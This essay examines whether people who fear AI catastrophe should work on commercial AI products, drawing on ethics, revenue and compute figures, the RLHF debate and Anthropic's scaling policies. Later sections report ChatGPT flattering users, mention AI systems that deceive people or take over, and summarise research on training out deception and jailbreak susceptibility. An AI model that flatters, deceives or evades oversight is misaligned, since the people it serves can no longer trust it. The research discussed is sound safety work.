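# Should AI Safety Researchers Work on Commercial AI Products? Rule-Based and Outcome-Based Views

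## What is the disagreement, and which kinds of work does it concern?

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe take jobs at the companies building it, while others with the same fear refuse on principle. Suppose a software engineer with this fear gets an offer from a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. She would do product work (building, improving, selling or supporting AI systems for customers), in her case writing features for a paid chatbot. One friend tells her to accept if she expects the world to go better with her in that job than with her doing something else. Another tells her to refuse because nobody should help build something that may kill everyone, and her hopeful guess about her own influence doesn't change that.

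The essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025) opens with engineers asking this question and always being told "No". *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives its recommendation as "it's complicated".

Anthropic, which develops the technology, gave one of the clearer short accounts of the fear in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It concedes that nobody knows how to train very powerful AI systems so that they reliably behave well. A chess novice has trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves, and people may be in the same position with a system that is more competent than they are and has goals that conflict with theirs. Rapid progress would also unsettle economies and relations between states. Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals do, could then push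 companies or governments into deploying systems they have no good reason to trust. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that the technology has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, though he still took a job at Anthropic. Many experts reject this whole picture. 80,000 Hours names Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2024, as a prominent sceptic.

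An engineer who sides with LeCun can weigh the offer like any other, by the pay, the colleagues and the usefulness of the product. One who shares the fear can't, because she thinks she would be helping a project that may end in disaster. But the same belief also gives her a reason to accept, since she may be one of the few people able and willing to do safety work (work whose main aim is to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm), and those same companies have the strongest models to do it on.

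### From training runs to subscriptions

Jobs in AI vary widely in how closely they involve the most powerful models. The closest is training even larger models, which is the clearest example of capabilities work, meaning work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Some of this work causes acceleration, which means it brings forward the date when AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe exists. 80,000 Hours judges that scaling, or training bigger models with more computing power and more data, probably contributes most to acceleration. Better model designs, better algorithms and cleaner data may also contribute a good deal.

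After the main training run, other staff adjust the model's behaviour in a stage called post-training. Much alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, happens in or near this stage. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Anthropic argues that RLHF was safety research, because later safety methods built on it and because it may give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* lists RLHF as a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. Both descriptions can be right, because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim.

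People disagree about how much that overlap matters. For *Anonymous advice* (2023), 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities, and published, without names, the 11 answers it received. One respondent argued that aligning a language model makes it more useful but does not greatly improve its understanding of the world, which the respondent considered the source of most of the danger. Another thought the line between capabilities and safety was so fuzzy that it often should not guide people's choices.

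The careers guide ranks post-training and applications below scaling as causes of acceleration. That ranking dates from August 2024 and is based on the assumption that the next generation of models will improve mostly through scale, data and algorithms. If reinforcement learning after the main training run now produces a large share of the gains, post-training work should rank higher.

The engineer's chatbot job comes next, along with sales, marketing and publicity. People in these roles don't directly make models more capable, but they bring in customers and investors whose money can fund the next training run. This is why 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies accelerate progress, and why it advises readers to avoid these roles unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. Seniority matters too. One respondent in *Anonymous advice* said that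 fundraising and hype-making publicity have unusually large effects on capabilities and teach little that is useful for later safety work.

How closely a job involves the models is only a rough guide to its effects. An information security engineer who stops thieves from copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) works directly with it, and 80,000 Hours guesses that this job does good however responsible the employer is. A publicist may never touch the model but still speed up the development of its successor. Whether the work stays secret can matter as much as the task itself. Several of the anonymous respondents worried mainly about staff publishing their advances, since a published method helps every competitor.

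Companies that build applications on another company's model, such as a tool for doctors, are further removed from frontier development because they don't train frontier models themselves. The careers guide's alternatives to frontier companies include firms that make AI products without pushing the technology towards its most powerful forms, and it mentions medicine and decision-making as useful fields. One of the survey's harshest respondents, who saw no plan anywhere for surviving advanced AI, also thought it acceptable to work at AI companies that neither advance frontier capabilities nor excite newcomers into joining the field. Companies that build on a frontier model do normally pay its developer for each use, so they still add to the developer's revenue.

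Independent safety companies are a harder case. If one sells developers software that tests models for dangerous abilities or monitors them in use, the software may prevent an accident but may also make the next release easier to ship. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that developers can use even an evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a target and train models to score higher on it. But the essay also recommends working at outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so its concern is more with who uses a test and for what than with testing itself.

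The last case is paying for a subscription. A subscriber contributes a little money and no labour, but Scott Alexander's *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) includes money, along with support and encouragement, in describing the rule that some campaigners suspect they should follow. Someone who looks only at results can almost ignore one monthly payment. If supporting such a company is wrong in itself, even a small payment may still be wrong.

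### Outcomes, rules and mixtures

The engineer's first friend reasons as a consequentialist. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right or wrong according to its outcome compared with the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* (2003) says that normative properties "depend only on consequences". On this view, the job title doesn't matter morally in itself. The engineer has to estimate how much the job would speed up dangerous AI, how much good she could do in it, what she would do otherwise, and her replaceability, which is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she declined it.

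Her second friend reasons as a deontologist. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they would lead to a better outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the contrast with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Under a simple consequentialism, the surgeon should kill the one if nothing else depends on the choice. The familiar forms of deontology forbid killing the patient. They forbid killing even to prevent several other killings, because each person's duty is to keep the rule rather than to minimise how often people break it.

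The corresponding charge against the engineer would be complicity, since she kills nobody herself. Someone is complicit when they contribute to a wrong that others carry out, and so share moral responsibility for it.

Many people in the AI debate combine the two views. They try to bring about good outcomes but also accept a few deontological bars. A deontological bar is a firm rule against a kind of act, and a good expected outcome does not by itself override it. Alexander calls such people "constraint consequentialists". They would first ask whether a bar forbids taking the job, and compare outcomes only if none does. 80,000 Hours endorses a weaker rule of thumb. It finds the rule "don't do work whose primary effect is to accelerate progress" reasonable in many cases, but lets a large enough reduction in risk outweigh it.

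Rule consequentialism combines the two ideas differently, by selecting rules solely for the goodness of their consequences and then using those rules to determine which acts are wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule Consequentialism*, 2003). A rule consequentialist could refuse the chatbot job even while suspecting that taking it would turn out slightly better this time.

Consequentialists and deontologists can each argue for or against taking these jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, which answers with a flat "No", argues that frontier companies mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, that most of their safety work excuses further scaling, and that one more researcher will not noticeably improve the odds. These are all claims about effects, so disproving them would remove most of the case for refusing. *Why I think it's net harmful to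 do technical safety research at AGI labs* applies similar reasoning to jobs with "safety" in the title. It argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help turn them into products, and that managers can reassign researchers to work they did not agree to do.

A rule-based thinker can also accept safety researchers working on commercial products. According to the encyclopedia's entry on deontology, some versions of the view forbid causing an evil but do not categorically forbid enabling another person to cause it. Someone who holds such a version may conclude that writing chatbot features while colleagues train the dangerous model breaks no absolute rule, and that good enough consequences could justify it. Some of these versions also exempt a person who merely accelerates an evil that is about to happen anyway, like a climber who cuts the rope to a companion already falling to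 his death. This exemption fits AI badly because an AI catastrophe would result from the developers' own work, and few people who fear one regard it as certain.

Other rules permit the work under certain conditions. William Saunders writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that he wants to work towards developing dangerous technology only "if there is truly no better way". An engineer could follow that principle strictly and still accept the work if she had looked hard for a better way and found none. One possible better way is to campaign for capability restraint, meaning limits on or a halt to the development of more powerful AI, ideally by enforced agreement.

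Some people reach the same conclusion on both rule-based and outcome-based grounds. The respondent who saw no plan for surviving advanced AI called publishing capabilities advances unacceptable "consequentialistically, deontologically, or as a human being".

### How the dispute developed

Much of the argument has been about Anthropic, which announced itself in May 2021 with $124 million of investment. Dario Amodei, previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, previously its vice-president of safety and policy, founded the company, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In its launch announcement the company promised research on making large AI systems steerable, interpretable and robust, and Dario Amodei said it expected to focus on research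 in the immediate term. By March 2023 it had begun deploying its model Claude and was arguing publicly that serious safety research needs frontier models. In June of that year 80,000 Hours published the first version of its careers guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, which held that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk. The August 2024 revision says "some roles", and Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours explained that events in the intervening year had made the organisation more concerned about working for these companies. The guide discloses that a co-founder of 80,000 Hours' largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Most of this argument was about the effects of working at such companies. The moral question became more explicit in November 2025, when Carlsmith, explaining his move, distinguished whether such work does good from whether it is deontologically permissible.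 In 2026 Alexander's essay on deontological bars drew a published reply, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*.

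## Does work on AI products speed up dangerous AI?

The engineer with the chatbot offer wouldn't train any models herself, so if her work speeds up dangerous AI, it mostly does so through money. A better chatbot wins customers and brings in revenue. That revenue and the excitement around a popular product attract investors and draw other firms into the business. Developers then use the investment to buy computing power and train stronger models. Only some of these steps have good evidence, and the rest are closer to assumptions.

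### From customers to computing power

Customers do pay for AI products. OpenAI's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). The figures for 2026 are less certain. In August, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) that the figure had passed $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios put it near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources. A jump of that size in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, so the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to one unnamed source in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops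 $65 billion, source says* (2026).

These totals don't measure how much a particular piece of product work earns. Customers may be paying mostly for a stronger underlying model, in which case capabilities work brings in most of the money and the engineer's features add a little.

Investors have responded to the growth. In June, Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is the best evidence that a product can also draw in competitors. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), recounts that after OpenAI unveiled its GPT-3 model in 2020, the head of Google Research urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders took up the idea only after ChatGPT alarmed them, though GPT-3's results had been public for more than two years. Chinese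 companies and investors also held back until ChatGPT had shown that such models could make money. One anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey objected to this effect and told readers not to make AI companies look "super profitable and fundable".

The money does buy computing power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. But these companies also build data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Developers also need many of the new chips to run their products for subscribers, which leaves fewer for training. 80,000 Hours adds that AI companies compete for a finite supply of chips, talent and investment, so some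 of what one company gains is taken from the others.

More computing power has produced stronger models for years, which is why 80,000 Hours ranks scaling first among the causes of acceleration. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark conceded that this could change if returns to scale diminish or energy and chips run short, though they thought this unlikely. LeCun and other sceptics reject the premise that sufficiently strong models would be dangerous, and revenue figures are not evidence for or against it.

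Most of the chain holds for the industry as a whole, but it is much less useful for estimating how much one product or engineer adds. An application for doctors, for instance, passes only part of its revenue to a frontier developer. One participant in an online argument about ChatGPT guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up progress about a tenth as much as a dollar spent directly on building human-level AI, but admitted to "huge uncertainty" about the number.

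### The shorter route through coding tools

Coding products can speed up AI development even without attracting investment. A company that builds an AI coding assistant can give it to its own researchers, who use it to build the next model, which then powers a better assistant. An engineer who improves the assistant speeds up frontier research as soon as her colleagues start using the new version, even if no customer pays for it.

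Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much its AI speeds up its own work. Favaro and Clark reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call that "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

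Some of Anthropic's other tests come closer to research itself. In one, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and real training runs have far less room for improvement.

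Claude does worse at deciding what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful path. A separate copy of Claude judged that Mythos Preview would have suggested a better next step in 64% of them. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

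In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its research and development Claude carries out, using a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a human supervises (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, though Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, including the 26% it led (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

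The 26% figure in Anthropic's index warrants some caution because it is based on Claude's assessment of its own role. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

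However, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its September 2026 model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research attributable to AI. Favaro and Clark largely explain how this is consistent with eight times as much code. They cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. At Anthropic, human review of the new code has already become a bottleneck. If writing code takes 40% of the time on a research project and AI makes it eight times faster, the coding shrinks to 5% of the original time while the other 60% stays the same. The project then takes 65% as long, so its pace rises by about half. Coding would have to take up around 57% of the time for the eightfold speed-up to double the project's pace.

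A gain well short of doubling still matters a great deal when it applies to everything a frontier company does. The company's safety researchers use the same tools, so safety work gets faster too, but it is the smaller part of the effort. Reuters reports that in one week of July, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research carried out by AI. If work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. According to IT之家, the company also notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of staff effort could be considerably larger.

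### Human feedback and ChatGPT

People who disagree about this tend to argue about one case, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and OpenAI then used it in ChatGPT.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing RLHF. He worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 and left at the start of 2021. He was mainly interested in harder problems, such as how people could supervise an AI whose work they can't easily judge. The solutions he was considering, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, all needed a model that learns from expensive human evaluations. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical, so he and his colleagues set out to show that it worked.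 They first succeeded in 2017, and in 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving completed a version for language models. A follow-up project developed the method until it looked ready for production, and some of the team began applying it to products.

Christiano estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models did little damage. He guessed "wildly" that it put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

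He gave several reasons for thinking RLHF had mattered so little commercially. Simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers written by people, worked nearly as well. The more valuable RLHF became to companies, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it anyway (a form of the replaceability argument). And the safety researchers, who weren't trying to speed anything up, were far outnumbered by colleagues who were.

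A critic in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that its effect was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy for anyone to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT.

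Their disagreement narrowed once they compared numbers. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, which Christiano could accept. He estimated that OpenAI would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks if it had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, partly because the critic expected more of the new money to go directly into building human-level AI, and partly because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole. The critic attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF, or four to eight weeks or more, while Christiano attributed far less to it.

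Comparisons with models trained without RLHF might have settled how much it contributed, but neither of the two raised in the debate isolates the method well enough. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences. But the two versions may also have had different underlying data, and average scores on standard tests are weak evidence of how a chatbot copes with users who try to make it misbehave. The critic preferred the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, the critic concluded that RLHF made the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it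 repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not.

Another objection was that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. He answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters even if it would have happened eventually. That seems right, but it also applies to products, so someone who claims credit for bringing safety research forward has to accept some blame for bringing the chatbot forward.

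Christiano thought a better criticism was that he could have waited to work on RLHF, because the more ambitious methods he had hoped to build on it mostly didn't work on models as small as GPT-3. He also thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people did harm by helping to train large language models in the first place.

Physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, extended the criticism from RLHF to alignment work in general. He grants that such work reduces some risks, but argues that it also makes superhuman AI far easier to develop commercially, and he expects dangerous abilities to build up faster than institutions can deal with them. He argues that even a perfectly obedient system could help someone design a plague, and that developers can easily build or modify other systems so that they don't refuse. Christiano had compared avoiding RLHF in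 order to slow AI down with lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and people turn against them. The comparison works best if the main danger is an AI that ignores what people want, but Nielsen thinks the danger lies in the power AI gives people, and on that view making AI more useful adds to the danger.

By either estimate, one of the most successful software products in history moved the date by weeks or a few months. If the engineer were responsible for a thousandth of a similar product's effect, she would move the date by about forty minutes on a four-week estimate and by under three hours on a sixteen-week one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the job lets her do for safety.

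### Does fine-tuning still matter less than scale?

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours ranked fine-tuning and applications below scaling, based only on direct effects. In the same revision of its guide, it added that better post-training leads to better products, which attract investment that funds faster progress later.

The ranking's weak point is its assumption that fine-tuning leaves a model's basic abilities largely unchanged. That was reasonable for RLHF, which mostly made existing abilities easier to use. A month after the revision, OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. In this kind of training, the developer sets problems with answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program that must pass certain tests, and rewards the model for correct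 answers rather than for answers people like. Models trained this way became much better at mathematics and programming, the abilities AI research needs most.

Developers have since scaled up this stage too. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described delaying its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run until 28 August while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI treated that run as a major safety decision, so it doesn't belong in the same category as adjusting a chatbot's tone, even though both happen after the main training run.

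Scale still matters because reinforcement learning needs a strong model to start from and a great deal of computing power. Developers change both scale and reinforcement learning at once, so it's hard to tell from outside how much of the progress since 2024 came from each. But post-training as a whole no longer looks like the safer kind of work at a frontier company. The old ranking still seems right for work on a model's manner or its refusals, and for applications that outside companies build in fields such as medicine. Designing checkable coding problems for a frontier model is capabilities work by any reasonable definition, and improving the company's coding assistant may well speed up its research.

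### Could slowing down now make things worse later?

Even if product work speeds up AI progress, the speedup isn't necessarily harmful. One argument is that a delay now would lead to a more dangerous jump later. If developers stopped improving their models for five years while chip factories kept running, far more computing power would be available when someone started training again. The next models could then skip several stages that the world would otherwise have had time to study. People in the field call this a hardware overhang. Christiano makes a similar point about money. He would much rather reach transformative AI when training runs cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden increase in spending. He also expects most useful safety work to happen once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. He thinks these effects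 together cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

The overhang argument depends on chips accumulating whatever AI companies do. That was more plausible when people bought graphics chips mainly for games and cryptocurrency. If the enormous spending of 2026 depends on sales of AI products, weaker products would mean fewer chips and a smaller overhang. If the chips would arrive regardless, product work didn't speed up AI much. Either way, the argument is hard to use in defence of product work.

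Some safety problems may also need years of work before dangerous systems arrive. An anonymous respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without human-level AI to study and 10 years with it, in a world that survives only five years after human-level AI is invented. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years. The other half would take ten years at the slower rate, so they would need to start at least a decade before the invention, and each year of that decade lost to acceleration would leave a twentieth of the problem unsolved. Another respondent, more sympathetic to the overhang argument, agreed that much safety research doesn't need the most capable models. A commenter replying to Christiano objected that an overhang does harm only if somebody rushes to use it, which an enforced agreement on capability restraint could prevent.

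The other main defence of speed is that it matters who builds powerful AI first. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could reduce risk by moving faster if its lead kept less cautious projects out of the field, although this works only if such a company exists. One survey respondent thought that if powerful AI arrives early, fewer developers will be in a position to build it. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a company that stopped alone would mostly hand the lead to somebody else.

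Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though that doesn't make it wrong. Stopping alone achieves little, but that is no reason to go faster. Going faster would help only if a careful company's success discouraged its rivals, and so far success has tended to attract them, as ChatGPT's success attracted Google and the Chinese investors.

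## Does hands-on work on AI products make AI safer?

If the engineer accounts for a thousandth of a product like ChatGPT, the estimates above suggest she might bring dangerous AI forward by forty minutes to three hours. People who defend jobs like hers think the gain in safety can outweigh that. The gain could come from access to the strongest models for research, learning from failures that show up when customers use a product, money for safety research, or influence on other companies and governments. Someone can believe in one of these and doubt the others, and each needs different evidence.

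### Access to the strongest models

In March 2023, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to large models. It expects the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human level, and it says some safety methods, such as having models debate each other, work only on large models. It also says researchers need to see how a method holds up as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic adds that people who study a model's inner workings or retrain it have to develop such systems themselves, because renting a model as customers do isn't enough.

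How much this access is worth depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Anthropic says its work will make little difference if existing methods come close to solving the problem. It expects its research to matter most if the problem is hard but solvable. If nobody can solve it, the company's role would be to prove that and warn others, which helps only if governments and rivals listen.

Good evidence for this benefit would be a safety result that outsiders couldn't have produced and that carries over to the models people worry about. The best recent candidate is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. Anthropic used AI agents running on its Claude Opus 4.8 model as alignment researchers. Each agent worked on one known failing, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or giving in to a jailbreak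 (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules). The agent devised ways to train the failing out of a model, measured the results and tried again.

The agents found fixes for all ten failings they worked on, without making the models less capable. The fixes also worked on a test the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. Anthropic also tested ideas from experienced human researchers, and on average the agents beat the best of these after six hours of refinement. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. If a model had started honest in 60% of test cases, the agents would have brought it to 94% and the humans to 68%. The agents' many rounds of trial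 and error may explain much of that difference.

Only part of this research clearly needed a frontier company. Anyone who can pay for a strong coding agent could attempt something like the main experiment on a model with public weights. But Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which no outsider could have done. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on alignment. Published recipes for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data for this stage. The researchers do not claim to have aligned the model as a whole, because they treated and measured only the ten failings.

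Researchers already know how to score all ten failings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes fuzzy tasks, whose answers are hard to check. On those tasks, automated researchers might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even if the AI wasn't trying to sabotage the work, and the developers would then build the next model wrongly believing they had made it safe. The August study is therefore good evidence that inside access helps with problems people can already measure, but weak evidence about the problems that frighten the engineer most.

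She wouldn't get much of this access herself, either. Someone who writes chatbot features mostly works with the finished model, while a colleague on the alignment team can retrain an unreleased one.

### Learning from failures in real use

Anthropic also argued in 2023 that people can't plan safety methods far in advance and have to develop them by trial and error. It wanted an organisation that could quickly build new safety research into working systems. Much of this trial and error happens when customers use the products. The argument would be supported by a failure that testing missed and real use exposed, if it taught developers something they could apply to more dangerous systems.

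OpenAI had a failure like this in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and praise their bad ideas. The results of the company's automated tests and a small user trial had looked good. A few expert testers had felt something was off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It withdrew the update within days and promised to test for sycophancy before future launches.

That was an improvement, but it doesn't show that developers needed a mass-market product to discover the problem. Anthropic had listed sycophancy among the known failings of AI systems two years earlier. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the product helped cause the failure as well as reveal it.

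Jailbreaks are a better example of how work on products could make AI safer. Outsiders keep finding tricks that a company's own staff didn't think of, and Anthropic pays people to report them. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding more jailbreaks internally than the hundreds of participants in that program find together, which suggests how useful the outsiders have been. But a company could recruit such testers without selling subscriptions to millions of people.

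Developers learn much less about the worst dangers from real use. Anthropic expects that some problems may arise only once systems understand their own situation and can deceive people. Users won't report a deception they don't notice, and nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. A product builder can reasonably claim that real use teaches her about misuse and everyday reliability. To claim that it also helps prevent a takeover by a hostile AI, she would have to argue that the habits a company forms by fixing small failures will help it avoid a fatal one.

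### Money for safety research

In 2023, Anthropic argued for an institution that can work with large models and puts safety first. Large models are expensive, and selling products is one way to pay for them. To show that selling products makes AI safer, a defender would need to identify safety research that nobody would otherwise have funded and weigh it against the capabilities work that the same customers paid for.

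According to the Reuters figures in the last section, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, so other research received nearly sixteen times as much. If all of that other research were harmful, then to offset the harm, safety research would have to do about sixteen times as much good per unit of computing power as the rest did harm. This may be possible, because some of the other research may do little harm and safety projects tend to need less computing power, but it is a demanding condition for a company that says it exists largely to do safety research.

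The company's support for safety researchers counts as a benefit only to the extent that they achieve more than they would have without it. Some would have found other funding and studied smaller models. The engineer has no say over how her employer spends the revenue from her features, but she can give a large part of her own pay to independent safety research, and that may well be her most reliable contribution to such research.

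### The scaling policies as a test of influence

A company with a successful product might also change how others behave. 80,000 Hours lists ways a responsible frontier company could do this, including setting an example on safety practices, warning others credibly about dangers in its own models, and lobbying for useful laws. It thinks these efforts are more effective at the cutting edge, and that some are only possible there. The strongest evidence of this influence would be a rival or a government adopting a costly safeguard it would otherwise have skipped.

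Anthropic tried this in September 2023 with its responsible scaling policy, a set of if-then promises about models that did not exist yet. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

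In a February 2026 review, Anthropic (2026) thought the policy had worked well inside the company. To meet level 3, its researchers built classifiers, separate models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic also claimed some success outside the company. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's policy probably influenced both. Some companies also built similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require frontier developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic and GovAI both see the companies' voluntary frameworks as a model for those rules.

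The timing fits Anthropic's account, though others were also encouraging companies to adopt safety policies. METR, a non-profit evaluator with no product to sell, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it to companies in 2023. The British government also asked leading developers for written safety policies before its summit that November. METR's role suggests outsiders can produce influential ideas too, but legislators probably find it easier to require something a leading company already does.

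Anthropic's other hopes for the policy did not work out. It had expected that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such trials finish, developers have released stronger models. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

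Version 3.0 of the policy, introduced in the same review, dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaced the old requirements with a published list of safety goals, which it can miss without having to stop, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

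The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still includes promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that help to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases, but it didn't commit to doing so.

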